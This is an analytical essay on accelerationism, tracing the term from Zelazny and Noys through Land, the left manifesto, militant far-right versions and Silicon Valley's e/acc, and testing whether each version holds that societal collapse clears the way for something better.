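# Accelerationism and the claim that collapse clears the way for something better

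## What is accelerationism, and which versions count on collapse?

The collapse claim is that a general breakdown of society would clear the way for a better one. Some of the people who hold it call themselves accelerationists. Accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up the processes transforming society, above all capitalism and technology, instead of resisting them. It started among philosophers and bloggers, and its adherents now include socialists, opponents of democracy, Silicon Valley engineers and neo-Nazis, who agree on very little. Most versions of accelerationism do not include the collapse claim.

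Much of the confusion about accelerationism comes from conflating three claims. The speed claim is that faster technological progress is better. A person can believe this and still like existing institutions. For example, a health minister who wants the drug regulator to decide in one year instead of ten holds a modest form of it. The disruption claim is that breaking existing institutions tends to produce good outcomes. It need not involve technology. A voter who wants the party system smashed but has no opinion about computers can hold this claim alone.

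The collapse claim needs its own evidence, even though it resembles a stronger form of the disruption claim. When a single institution fails, others can limit the damage. A bankrupt firm's workers can draw benefits and look for other jobs, its creditors can go to court, and a competitor can buy the machinery. In a general breakdown, the benefits office, the court and the competitor fail too. Evidence that bankruptcies are good for an economy therefore doesn't show what happens when the economy itself collapses.

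Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political order, economic capacity and often population. A recession or a change of government, however bitter, does not qualify. A power vacuum is narrower and occurs when the ruling authority has gone and no successor controls the territory or its institutions. If a president flees and a week later nobody can say who commands the army, there is a power vacuum, even if farms and factories are working as before. A vacuum may close within days, or it may be the first stage of a collapse. People who say they want "the system" to fall often don't specify which of the two they mean.

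### Where the word came from

The word "accelerationism" appears in *Lord of Light*, a 1967 science-fiction novel by Roger Zelazny. The essay *The Techno-Deities of Roger Zelazny's "Lord of Light"* describes the setting as a colony planet where a band of technocrats has made itself immortal, monopolised all but the simplest technology and set itself up as the Hindu gods.

The political term came four decades later from Benjamin Noys, an opponent of the ideas it describes. In *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2014) recalls first meeting these ideas in the early 1990s in the work of Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick that wanted to push capitalism's dissolving effects beyond capital's control. He first called this "Deleuzian Thatcherism", after the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the British prime minister. When the ideas came back into circulation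 in the 2000s, he wanted a more exact label and chose "accelerationism". The word was already in Zelazny's novel, which he had read. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, traces its first appearance in this sense to Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*.

Noys meant the term as criticism. *u acc primer*, a text from inside the later movement, calls the coinage an insult and a joke, and apparently credits the cultural critic Mark Fisher with turning it into something people would call themselves. Fisher did take it up early, inviting Noys to an event called "Accelerationism" at Goldsmiths, in London, in September 2010. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, a blogger's history of the term, puts the beginning slightly earlier, among bloggers of the late 2000s. Either way, accelerationism began with a small circle arguing about why capitalism seemed to be speeding up and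 stagnating at once, and what the left could do about it.

The word then spread beyond that circle. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing manifesto under the name. In May 2017 a long *Guardian* article by Andy Beckett introduced the idea to a general readership, and by the end of the decade white supremacists were using the word for a programme of violence. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) followed in 2022. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds that fewer and fewer people now claim the position in debates. He sees the word surviving on the violent far right and in the upper levels of the corporate world.

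### Five versions

The table sorts the main versions by what their supporters want and expect. The last column applies the three claims as defined above, though supporters would not always use those words.

| Version | What supporters want to speed up | What they expect to break | What they expect to follow | Which claims they make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The technology that capitalism has developed | Capitalism's hold over technology; the infrastructure stays | A planned society after capitalism, with less work | Speed |
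| Right | Capitalism and technology together, free of democratic limits | Democratic government and, in the end, human control | Machine intelligence that outgrows humanity | Speed and disruption |
| Unconditional | Nothing, since the process needs no help | The belief that anyone can steer it | No particular outcome | None, as advice |
| Effective (e/acc) | All technology, AI first | Regulation and other brakes on development | An end to poverty and war; consciousness spreading through the universe | Speed, plus disruption of whatever slows it |
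| Militant | Social and racial conflict | Society as a whole | A white ethnostate | Disruption and collapse |

Only the militant version of accelerationism claims without qualification that collapse clears the way for something better. The left version is nearly the opposite. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013), Srnicek and Williams complain that capitalism now holds technology back through patent wars and small improvements to the same consumer gadgets, and that the shorter working week Keynes forecast in 1930 has never arrived. They want to take over and repurpose the existing systems of production, finance and logistics, which a collapse would destroy.

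Right-accelerationism is harder to place. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry drive each other faster, with no purpose beyond its own growth. On this account, intensifying capitalism is the same as destroying it, because capitalism works by constantly destroying itself. Land calls mankind the temporary host of this process and does not say whether people would be better off after a collapse, so his account only partly resembles the collapse claim. Only someone who counts a world run by machine intelligence as an improvement in itself could find the full claim here, and most people who hope that something good will come out of a crisis mean something different.

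Unconditional accelerationism developed online among people who refused to take either side. They reject the idea that anyone can or should manage the acceleration, so they have few actions to recommend. *u acc primer* treats "gotta go fast" as a crude misreading of accelerationism, almost as old as the word itself. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* objects to stagnation. It argues that capitalism is past its best, that something keeps it from changing into whatever would come next, and that more business as usual will go badly for everyone. These views are compatible with dreading a collapse.

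Supporters of e/acc want uninterrupted growth, and a general breakdown would disrupt it. They oppose regulators and people who urge caution, whom they see as a greater danger than the technology.

### The militant version

Militant accelerationism is a far-right, white supremacist doctrine of violence. Its adherents believe modern society is beyond saving and want to hasten its collapse so that they can build a racially exclusive state in the ruins. The doctrine goes back to American neo-Nazis of the 1970s, but its followers began using the word "accelerationism" only in the late 2010s, possibly through online circles where the far right overlapped with readers of Land. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 endorsed the doctrine. It has little to do with technology, and arguments about the pace of AI research don't bear on it. Most accounts say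 its adherents aim for total collapse, but Noys compares them with the Italian far right of the 1970s, which hoped that disorder would make people accept authoritarian rule. Xenogothic similarly thinks they want to provoke the existing system into defending itself. On those two readings, the plan relies on the state surviving and becoming harsher rather than collapsing.

### People who hope for a breakdown

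Some people outside the five versions also want things to get worse, for reasons unrelated to race war or machines. In November 2016 the philosopher Slavoj Žižek told the British programme *Channel 4 News* that he would vote for Donald Trump if he were American. He disliked Trump but thought he was the candidate more likely to disrupt the political status quo. The academic Richard Coyne has summed up the strategy as shocking the country to revive the left. Several commentators called this accelerationism.

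In both Žižek's reasoning and the collapse claim, a worse present is worth accepting because the damage will make room for something that could not otherwise start. But Žižek was betting only on the breakdown of a political consensus, in a country whose courts, currency and electricity supply would presumably keep working, so by the definitions above he was making the disruption claim. If the bet failed, its supporters could vote differently four years later, which they could not do after a societal collapse.

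Chinese opponents of Xi Jinping go further. *Accelerator-in-Chief*, an encyclopedia entry, explains their nickname for him, which spread on Twitter from early 2020. It plays on "Architect-in-Chief", a common title for Deng Xiaoping, who opened the Chinese economy. The joke is that Xi's own policies are hurrying the Communist Party towards its end, although some people use the name to mean that he is hurrying China into a rivalry with the superpowers. Some dissidents take the first meaning seriously. They think the system is past repair, so its opponents should stop trying to correct it and let it destroy itself.

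Some accelerationists try to hasten collapse by cheering their government on. The National Interest's *The Accelerationists* describes young Chinese internet users who post belligerent patriotic material, such as a call for China to invade California, that may be sincere or may be mockery. They share sarcasm and a dislike of Xi's brand of communism, but have no organisation or common plan for the country. The article also describes their fascination with the collapse of civilisation, and reports that many older dissidents feel a better China can come only after the present regime collapses.

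This is about as open a statement of the hope as one finds outside the far right. But it is weak evidence of how many people share that hope, because the article gives only an impression of a mood, and people watched by censors can use irony as cover. The dissidents' "ashes" could refer to either the end of the ruling party or the collapse of the society it rules. These are different outcomes, but where a single party runs the army, the courts and much of the economy, it is not obvious that anyone could end its rule without risking social collapse.

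### What the theorists say about it

Most of the founding theorists say they don't count on collapse. Srnicek and Williams call it naïve at best to trust that people will spontaneously create a new economic system after a revolution. Maya B. Kronic, who co-edited the standard anthology of accelerationist writing in 2014, has said that no accelerationist author ever proposed making capitalism's contradictions worse. Xenogothic explains the denial with an idea from the French philosophers of the 1970s, who thought capitalism feeds on its crises. If it does, another crisis is not a way to end it.

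The denials deserve some weight, but they do not quite settle how to understand the word. Armen Avanessian, Kronic's co-editor on the same anthology, has said that all accelerationist thought rests on the view that capitalism's contradictions must be met by aggravating them, which is more or less what Kronic says nobody believes. Beckett reported in the *Guardian* that accelerationists often see value in social and political upheaval for its own sake. Xenogothic objects that the article conflated conflicting positions. That seems fair, but accelerationists can hardly blame a journalist for the confusion when their own editors disagree on the point. Srnicek and Williams had stopped using the word by 2015, when they expanded their manifesto into the book *Inventing the Future*. Fisher attributed this to readers who kept taking the word to mean that things should get worse.

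## How did "the worse, the better" become a theory of technology?

The idea that worse conditions can bring a revolution closer is much older than the word "accelerationism". Marx gave an early statement of it in *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech he gave in Brussels on 9 January 1848 about what workers stood to gain from the end of tariffs. Britain had recently repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, and manufacturers were promising cheaper food. Marx expected employers to take the benefit for themselves by cutting wages.

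He had figures to show that tariffs were a small part of the problem. A hand-loom weaver earned 28 shillings a week in 1815 and 5 in 1843, while the grain duty had never cost a worker more than about threepence a week. In Manchester, 1,088 cotton spinners worked in 36 factories in 1829. By 1841 only 448 spinners remained, and they tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had. Machinery and competition for jobs were driving wages down, and free trade would increase both.

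Marx said he supported free trade only because it "hastens the social revolution". He argued that tariffs let workers blame the wrong thing for their poverty, and that once tariffs were gone, workers would see that their real enemy was capital. Free trade would also push the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme.

Marx's case for free trade was narrower than it sounds. He thought workers would suffer with or without tariffs, because tariffs were just another way to build up large-scale industry, which would end up in the world market anyway. So he chose the policy that might end their suffering sooner. He also expected the working class to take over, so he was not relying on breakdown alone. But the revolution he forecast did not come to Britain, which embraced free trade in the following decades.

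### What Chernyshevsky wrote

People usually attribute the slogan "the worse, the better" to Nikolai Chernyshevsky, the Russian socialist whose novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) inspired a generation of revolutionaries. The claim that he used it rests mostly on reputation, and he certainly did not invent it. John Adams, the former American president, used the phrase in an 1814 letter about the approach of the American Revolution, fourteen years before Chernyshevsky was born.

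Chernyshevsky did write something that sounds like "the worse, the better". In one of his novels, the character Volgin, who speaks for the author, is asked whether liberals or landlords should carry out the plan to free the Russian serfs, which became law in 1861. Volgin says it "will even be better if the landlords do it", although the landlords wanted to give the peasants no land. Lenin quotes the passage in his 1894 pamphlet *What the “Friends of the People” Are*.

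Volgin preferred the landlords' plan, which looked harsher, because he thought it would do the peasants less harm. Under the liberal plan they would have to pay for their land, and he expected the payments to ruin them. The landlords' plan was simpler and would probably burden them less. Lenin adds an argument closer to Marx's, that landlords who acted openly would be better than landlords who hid their interests behind a compromise. Neither says here that peasants should become poorer so that they will rebel.

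### Going further into the market

Marx and Chernyshevsky were judging particular policies. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari applied a similar thought to capitalism as a whole. The economist Samir Amin was then advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path, if there is one, might instead be to go further into the market, because the process at work there had not gone nearly far enough. They took the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche, who had written in a notebook that people should hasten the levelling of Europeans instead of holding it back.

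They call this process deterritorialization, the dissolving of fixed social forms. In a farming village, custom might settle what a man does for a living, whom he can marry and which lord he serves. When he leaves for a factory town, those ties loosen. He can sell his labour to anyone who will buy it, and nobody there cares who his grandfather was. Capitalism does this on a huge scale, to land, skills and beliefs as well as people.

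Reterritorialization is the return of fixed forms, often in a new shape. The man from the village now has a foreman, a rented house, a national flag and perhaps a church that preaches thrift. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism always breaks old bonds to set labour and money moving and, at the same time, ties people down again so that somebody can profit from them. They hoped the loosening might outpace the tying down.

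The passage consists mainly of questions and a "perhaps", but readers have made a great deal of it. Shaviro (2015), a critic with some sympathy for accelerationism, thinks in *No Speed Limit* that they have read it much more broadly than Deleuze and Guattari intended. It was partly a provocation aimed at Amin's advice. Three years after it appeared, the Khmer Rouge did cut Cambodia off from the world market, with calamitous results, though Shaviro does not blame Amin for their crimes. He adds that the opposite policy did not lead to liberation either. Many poor countries opened their markets from the 1980s onwards, often under pressure from the World Bank, and got stagnation and widespread poverty.

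Deleuze and Guattari also changed the account of how capitalism would end. Marx expected it to end because it would drive workers and owners into open conflict. Deleuze and Guattari wrote that nothing had ever died of contradictions. If that is right, making the conflict worse won't end capitalism, and whatever does end it has to come from the loosening.

### Workers who enjoy it

Jean-François Lyotard, another French philosopher of the period, took this to an extreme. *A Marxist heresy?* quotes him in 1972 predicting that capitalism would never perish of bad conscience, only "through excess". Two years later, in *Libidinal Economy*, he wrote that nineteenth-century English workers had enjoyed the exhaustion of working in mines and foundries, and the ruin of their own bodies. They also enjoyed, he claimed, losing their peasant identity and seeing their families and villages dissolve into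 the anonymity of suburbs and pubs. He expected readers to be disgusted and invited them to spit on him.

A claim about what millions of workers felt needs evidence from workers, and Lyotard's passage has none, though some people must have been glad to get away from the village. Marx's 1848 speech does give evidence about workers. It quotes a free-trader's own account of 50,000 London hand-loom weavers on the edge of starvation, and of weavers in Dacca who died of hunger when English machine-made cloth took their market. Lyotard later recanted the book.

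The provocation serves the argument by removing the link Marx made between suffering and revolt. People who enjoy their exploitation have no reason to revolt against it, so only more capitalism can bring capitalism to an end.

In *The Persistence of the Negative*, Noys attacked these French writings as an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse. By their logic, as he described it, if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, the radical's task is to make capitalism more radical. Noys, accelerationism's first critic, applied the old slogan "the worse, the better" to this logic. *A Marxist heresy?* reports that he reads the French books as products of the libertarian mood that followed the uprising of May 1968, written by people who had given up on state socialist planning and hoped that capitalism's own energies would bring about change.

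### Land's argument

Nick Land brought technology into the theory. He and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant led the Warwick group, whose members studied French philosophy alongside *Neuromancer*, *Terminator* and jungle music. Maya B. Kronic, a former member then publishing as Robin Mackay, recalled in a 2014 interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*, that the group wanted its writing to belong to the same world as the films and the records. The writing does contain an argument, but this approach makes the argument hard to separate from the science fiction.

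Land's argument starts from the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When the room gets too warm, it turns the heating down, so the temperature stays about the same. In positive feedback, each change makes the next one bigger. Land sees capitalism as a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry, which depends less with every round on anyone's decision to keep it going. He translates Deleuze and Guattari into these terms, treating whatever holds society in place as negative feedback and deterritorialization as positive feedback.

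On this view, human politics slows change. Laws, welfare and elections work like a thermostat, correcting any drift that somebody dislikes. In the 1990s Land called this whole apparatus the "Human Security System". According to Kronic, he saw it as holding back an intelligence that was making itself more sophisticated.

The 2017 essay adds a reason for thinking the brake is failing. Deciding takes time, and acceleration keeps shortening the time available. By the time a legislature has agreed what to do about one technology, the next has arrived, so events increasingly happen without anyone deciding on them. Land compares the collapse of society's ability to make decisions to the small atomic explosion that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

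In Land's account, capitalism ends in machine intelligence. One of his 1990s essays describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Land does not regret that humans would be replaced, and some participants in current debates about AI also accept it.

The point about time is the most persuasive part of Land's argument. Legislatures do react slowly, and faster change makes the delay matter more. But someone who accepts this can reach the opposite conclusion, that people should build quicker institutions or slow down the technology until the existing ones can cope. To rule that out, Land would also have to show that the runaway process is already beyond anyone's control, which does not follow from the slowness of legislatures.

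### States with a chief executive

Land left Warwick at the end of the 1990s and later moved to China. In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) he took up the ideas of the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wanted to replace democracies with states that operate like companies. A chief executive would run each state for its owners. Residents would have no vote, but they could leave, as a company's customers can.

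This partly follows from the earlier argument. If voters are the brake, a state without voters will have less of a brake. But Land had also changed his mind. The Warwick group had hoped to get beyond capital's control, and *A Marxist heresy?* points out that his later writings drop the prospect of any future without capitalism. That prospect was the only part of the theory that resembled a promise of something better after destruction. Effective accelerationism later drew on Land, but its supporters are far more optimistic about what will happen to people.

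The company-state also conflicts with a philosophy of escape. Jiménez de Cisneros presented Kronic with a description of neoreaction, the political movement around these ideas, as wanting a return to traditional monarchy and an ethnically defined nation. Kronic answered that Land had never pretended to be left-wing, and that people should read the essay before assuming how awful it was. That may be fair, but monarchy and ethnic borders are old, fixed social forms, and Deleuze and Guattari called the return to such forms reterritorialization.

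### What Land left out

Land writes in 2017 that "deterritorialization is the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about," and he doesn't mention reterritorialization at all. Shaviro thinks Land ignores this half of the theory. Srnicek and Williams make the same complaint in their manifesto, citing the Thatcher and Reagan governments, which deregulated the economy while calling for a return to Victorian family and religious values.

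The omission matters because the two halves together lead to a different conclusion. Land admits that some things slow capitalism down, which he calls "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", but he treats them as separate from capitalism. If they are, removing them would leave pure acceleration, and a politics of removing them makes sense. But if Deleuze and Guattari are right, capitalism creates its own restraints, because no one can earn a profit without property, contracts and a state to enforce them. A firm that has wrecked an old industry, for example, will patent its new product and lobby for protection. Speeding capitalism up would then also speed up the creation of restraints, so there would be no reason to expect it to collapse.

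The financial crisis of 2008 is a fair test of Land's view, and it counts against it. Banks had used new financial instruments to remove old limits on lending, and the system nearly failed. The American government then rescued the largest banks, which, Shaviro notes, allowed them to resume the same practices. He cites the geographer David Harvey's argument that capitalism gains a new basis for profit when war or falling asset values destroy its earlier achievements. Shaviro thinks the crises that Marx hoped would threaten capitalism now help to renew it.

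### Unconditional accelerationism

By 2017 Land thought the left version had turned back into ordinary socialism, and he looked to the unconditional accelerationists to carry accelerationism forward. Their refusal to take sides follows from his picture of a circuit that runs itself. If it does, nobody controls it from outside, and left and right are both wrong to think they can direct it. These writers call their stance "antipraxis".

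Mark Fisher, who had been at Warwick with Land, thought a view like this could end in political nullity. Kronic conceded that it might, but made the logically sound point to Jiménez de Cisneros that nobody should dismiss it merely because it doesn't satisfy our need to feel that we shape history.

These writers inherit a more serious problem from Land, who describes human politics as a drag on the process. Politics cannot be a drag if it has no effect. If it does slow the process, people have at least some influence over the pace, and they can choose what to slow and what to leave alone. An unconditional accelerationist could instead argue that nobody can predict where such choices will lead. This is more plausible, but not knowing the outcome is a poor reason for leaving a process alone.

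### Taking over the machinery

Srnicek and Williams wanted to keep the interest in technology and get rid of the fatalism. Their 2013 manifesto begins with the disasters they hope to prevent: climate breakdown, which they say threatens the survival of the present human population, then mass starvation and new wars over resources. They complain that politics lacks new ideas just as these threats are multiplying.

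They agree with Land that capitalism is fast but deny that it accelerates. Acceleration, as they use the word, includes finding new directions, while capitalism only moves faster within fixed limits. The slightly improved gadgets they complain about arrive quickly but don't open up new directions. Their complaint draws on Marx's 1859 theory that property relations first help technology develop and eventually hold it back, at which point an era of social revolution begins.

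Srnicek and Williams support taking over what capitalism has built, and quote Lenin, who wrote in 1918 that socialism was inconceivable without large-scale capitalist engineering. Shaviro takes an example from the critic Fredric Jameson, who scandalised some on the left by finding something utopian in Wal-Mart. The company's system for moving goods around the world exists to make money, but a socialist society would need a very similar one to spare people pointless work.

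Kronic gave Jiménez de Cisneros a blunter reason for keeping the machinery, one further than most accelerationist statements from the hope that collapse will clear the way. Kronic argued that the planet has so many people that if the world retreated from globalisation into local food and local power, many of them "would simply have to die off".

The manifesto calls for an intellectual network modelled on the Mont Pelerin Society, the group of economists who prepared the ground for free-market politics after the Second World War. It also calls for popular control of the media and a new form of class power built from scattered groups of insecure workers. Srnicek and Williams think the left has made a fetish of openness and needs some secrecy and central authority. Their model of economic planning is Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile in the early 1970s to manage state industry with computers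 and economic models. It failed, as did similar Soviet experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. Srnicek and Williams blame the political and technological limits of the time, which may be fair, but they have no working example.

Even friendly readers had doubts about the manifesto. Its phrase "maximal mastery" over society and its environment alarmed Shaviro. If technologies always outgrow the purposes of their makers, as the manifesto says they outgrow capitalism's, they'll outgrow the purposes of socialist planners too. *A Marxist heresy?* finds that the manifesto relies mainly on repurposing, an old idea on the left, and that it conflates speeding up with steering. Kronic thought the manifesto's hardest task was to provide a motive for progress that could replace consumer capitalism, and wasn't sure it had one.

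Land replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was wholly artificial. He argued that whatever can keep social change accelerating will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so a left-wing accelerationism can never get started. On this view, anyone who took over the factories and kept improving them would still be running capitalism, even if they called it something else.

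Land defines capital as whatever accelerates, so his claim does not rest on evidence such as the failure of the Chilean and Soviet experiments, though that might seem to support it. By his definition, the Soviet space programme was capital while it was beating the Americans into orbit, and a bank that lives on old patents is not. This makes his statement true of every possible economy, and it is no longer about private ownership or markets, which Srnicek and Williams wanted to abolish. If Land means capitalism in the ordinary sense, he is making a factual claim that governments and public bodies cannot drive technology forward without it. That claim is open to dispute, and the essay offers no evidence for it.

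### Did anyone want things to get worse?

In the interview with Jiménez de Cisneros, Kronic denied that any accelerationist author wanted to worsen capitalism's contradictions, and the philosophers James Trafford and Pete Wolfendale have said much the same. Fisher, more constructively, held that capitalism produces desires and processes it cannot contain, and that accelerationists should speed these up, including whatever capitalism obstructs.

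In a strict sense the denial holds up fairly well. To advocate worsening contradictions, in the Marxist sense, is to want the conflict between workers and owners to intensify until it breaks the system. Deleuze and Guattari didn't think contradictions destroyed anything. Lyotard's workers enjoy their condition, so they have no grievance to intensify, and Land has no interest in a workers' revolution. Srnicek and Williams want less work and better planning. Only Marx's speech, which is older than any of these writers' texts, fits the accusation exactly. But Land, the movement's best-known theorist, quoted that speech in 2017 as Marx's own accelerationist fragment, which makes the denial awkward.

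Noys made a broader charge, that these writers wanted more of a destructive process because they hoped for what lay beyond it. Lyotard did want that in 1972, when he wrote that destruction could only come from "an even more liquid liquidation". So did Land in the 1990s, when, according to Shaviro, he celebrated dissolution even to the point of death. Kronic nearly concedes this, describing Land's work from that period as reckless and as abandoning all caution about what capitalism might do to people and the planet.

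Shaviro, who likes much of the movement, likewise says accelerationists hope to make present conditions explode by "exacerbating" them. He opens his book with *Pop Apocalypse*, a satirical novel by Lee Konstantinou in which a school of Marxists tries to bring on the revolution by helping markets spread worldwide. In practice, nobody can tell them apart from the most ruthless capitalists. The satire applies to anyone who thinks the way out of capitalism is more capitalism, but not to Srnicek and Williams, who want to change who controls the machinery.

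Noys's label therefore suits the French writers and the early Land much better than it suits the manifesto, even though the manifesto made the label popular on the left.

### Does speeding capitalism up break it?

Franco Berardi, an Italian Marxist, argues that the plan to end capitalism by intensifying it rests on two assumptions, and he rejects both. One is that faster cycles of production will make capitalism too unstable to survive. Berardi answers that the power of capital has never depended on stability. Debts fall due and prices adjust whether or not anyone is governing sensibly, so a system that runs on these automatic mechanisms can survive a great deal of chaos, though the people living in it may find the chaos much harder to bear.

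The plan also assumes that the possibilities contained in capitalism are bound to come about. Berardi objects that other forces can block a possibility indefinitely. Shaviro makes the point with a match, which could start a fire but won't if nobody strikes it or if the wind blows it out. Marx himself described the tendencies of capitalism as having counteracting factors. Žižek similarly thinks accelerationism is far too optimistic, because it treats one of several possible outcomes of present trends as settled.

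Vincent Le, a philosopher who has written at length on Land, argues that companies will slow innovation down when that protects their profits. A company with a successful product has good reason to delay whatever would replace it, by buying up the rival or suing it. This is damaging to Land because his theory expects companies to speed innovation up. It also fits the manifesto's complaint about patent wars. It does not prove that innovation slows overall, since competitors push the other way, and the balance surely differs between industries and periods. But a theory that identifies capitalism with acceleration can't account for companies pushing in both directions.

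Shaviro's own objection is that nobody can know what will follow if people push an entire economic system until it explodes. He borrows Keynes's distinction between risk, where the odds can be worked out, as with rolling a die, and uncertainty, where they can't. The explosion could bring something new or a far harsher version of what already exists, and nobody has a basis for putting odds on either.

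Shaviro takes the harsher version from *Market Forces*, a thriller by Richard K. Morgan. Most people in the novel live in violent squalor behind barbed wire, while executives compete for contracts by duelling to the death in their cars, and investment firms fund civil wars for a share of the proceeds. Capitalism has gone about as far as it can go, and nothing has replaced it. Shaviro concludes that accelerationism should be a programme for art before it is one for politics, because a novelist can follow a trend to its end without anyone having to live with the result.

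## What do Silicon Valley's accelerationists expect disruption to do?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) keeps Nick Land's picture of capitalism as a kind of machine intelligence, but its supporters expect the process to end in abundance. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist then working at Google, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He has since founded a chip company called Extropic. *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis, welcomes e/acc as an "overdue corrective" to Silicon Valley's gloom.

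The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In the transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls that the founders met in Twitter's audio rooms and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. In a mid-2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said he had deliberately taken the opposite extreme because Twitter rewarded extremes and he wanted to pull opinion away from regulation. His slogans are therefore probably a little more extreme than his views, though he defended most of them at length in the same interview.

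### The argument from physics

The movement's main text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by Beff Jezos and bayeslord. It starts from free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. A plant, for example, takes in sunlight, uses it to grow and repair itself, and gives off heat that is too spread out to do more work. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that life began through a process he calls dissipative adaptation, in which matter with energy flowing through it tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of that energy.

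The *Notes* infer from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. Organisms that copy themselves capture more than those that don't, and intelligent ones find sources that others miss. Companies and states also capture energy, on a larger scale, and capitalism moves resources towards those that do it best. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that people should help this process and follow the "will of the universe".

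They measure success on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation all the energy of its star, and a Type III civilisation all the energy of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is the power a civilisation uses in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at about 0.73. Each further tenth of a point takes ten times as much power. Verdon advises people choosing a career to find the work that would do most to move civilisation up this scale.

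The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant. The theorem explains why a broken egg never reassembles itself. But the formula compares breaking with unbreaking, so it doesn't by itself imply that an egg sitting in its box is exponentially likely to break. To predict which of two futures will happen, a physicist also needs to know how easily each can get started. So the *Notes* claim much more than the theorem supports.

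Dissipating energy is also an odd thing to admire. By that measure alone, a forest fire ranks above the forest, because it releases in an afternoon the energy that trees took a century to store. Verdon now adds a second measure, how long a life form lasts, which ranks the forest higher.

### From what happens to what is good

Even if the physics in the *Notes* were right, it would not settle what people should do. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. Everything the doctor says about the nitrogen cycle may be true, but it is not a reason to leave the cancer untreated.

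Verdon answers this kind of objection by saying that energy is at least objective. He told Manifold that, from the standpoint of physics, suffering is "not even an objective thing". He considers pain a noisy signal that an organism may be about to die, so he thinks it makes more sense to aim at survival than at the signal. He has a fair point against people who want to maximise pleasure, since a world of drugs and slot machines might do well by that standard.

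But explaining why a feeling evolved doesn't settle what it is worth. Parents love their children because ancestors who loved theirs left more descendants. A father who learns this doesn't decide that passing on his genes would have been as good as raising his children.

Verdon doesn't rely entirely on his own measure either. His nightmare is a world government that uses a single powerful AI to manufacture the public's consent, and he said he would rather die than let it happen. He thinks such a government would stifle progress and eventually lose the planet to an asteroid, so it would score low on his measure. But he also called it "no way to live", a judgement about the people under it that can't be derived from a count of joules.

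His other defence is that nobody can stop the process, so people must "accelerate or die". He argues that if half the world slows its AI research, the other half will dominate. That may well be a reason for a country to keep up with its rivals, but it isn't a reason to think the winner will be good. The claim that nobody can stop the process is also hard to reconcile with his fear that advocates of a pause might succeed. The unconditional accelerationists inherited much the same difficulty from Land.

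### Many AIs instead of one

The *Notes* treat worries about AI as mostly a lack of courage, but Verdon recognises one serious danger, a large gap in capability between whoever has the best AI and everyone else. His remedy is to spread AI widely through open-source models and competing companies. He wants Americans to have a right to own computing power, modelled on the right to bear arms.

His first reason is that a central authority, however clever, can take in only a little of the information scattered through a society. The second is that a single point of control attracts people who want to seize it, so a well-meaning laboratory could build the most powerful system in the world and then lose control of it to somebody worse. Effective altruists who trust one careful company should take the second reason seriously.

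Whether competition would keep the gap between AI systems small depends on how fast they improve. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI improves exponentially, a system that is 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, because better systems also do better research, the lead widens. Suppose two systems start with abilities of 1.1 and 1, and each improves at a rate proportional to the square of its ability. By the time the weaker system reaches 10, the stronger one has reached 110 and is eleven times as able.

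Verdon thinks the physical limits of computation rule out a sudden leap, and if he is right, his safeguard could work. But in the same interview he said that Anthropic, a private company with several strong rivals, seemed close to creating a single dominant AI, even though he thinks there is no market demand for one. If Anthropic was that close, competition was already failing to prevent the outcome he fears.

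### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had put "e/acc" on his social media profile, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues from economics instead of thermodynamics. He says growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology.

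He trusts markets to choose the technology because prices gather knowledge that no central planner could collect, and a firm that loses its customers must change or close. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. He wants to raise the whole world's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand, which would carry humanity past Type I on Sagan's formula.

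Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". His examples are starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation, pandemics and poverty. All of these existed before industry, so they don't show that technology can fix the harms it causes.

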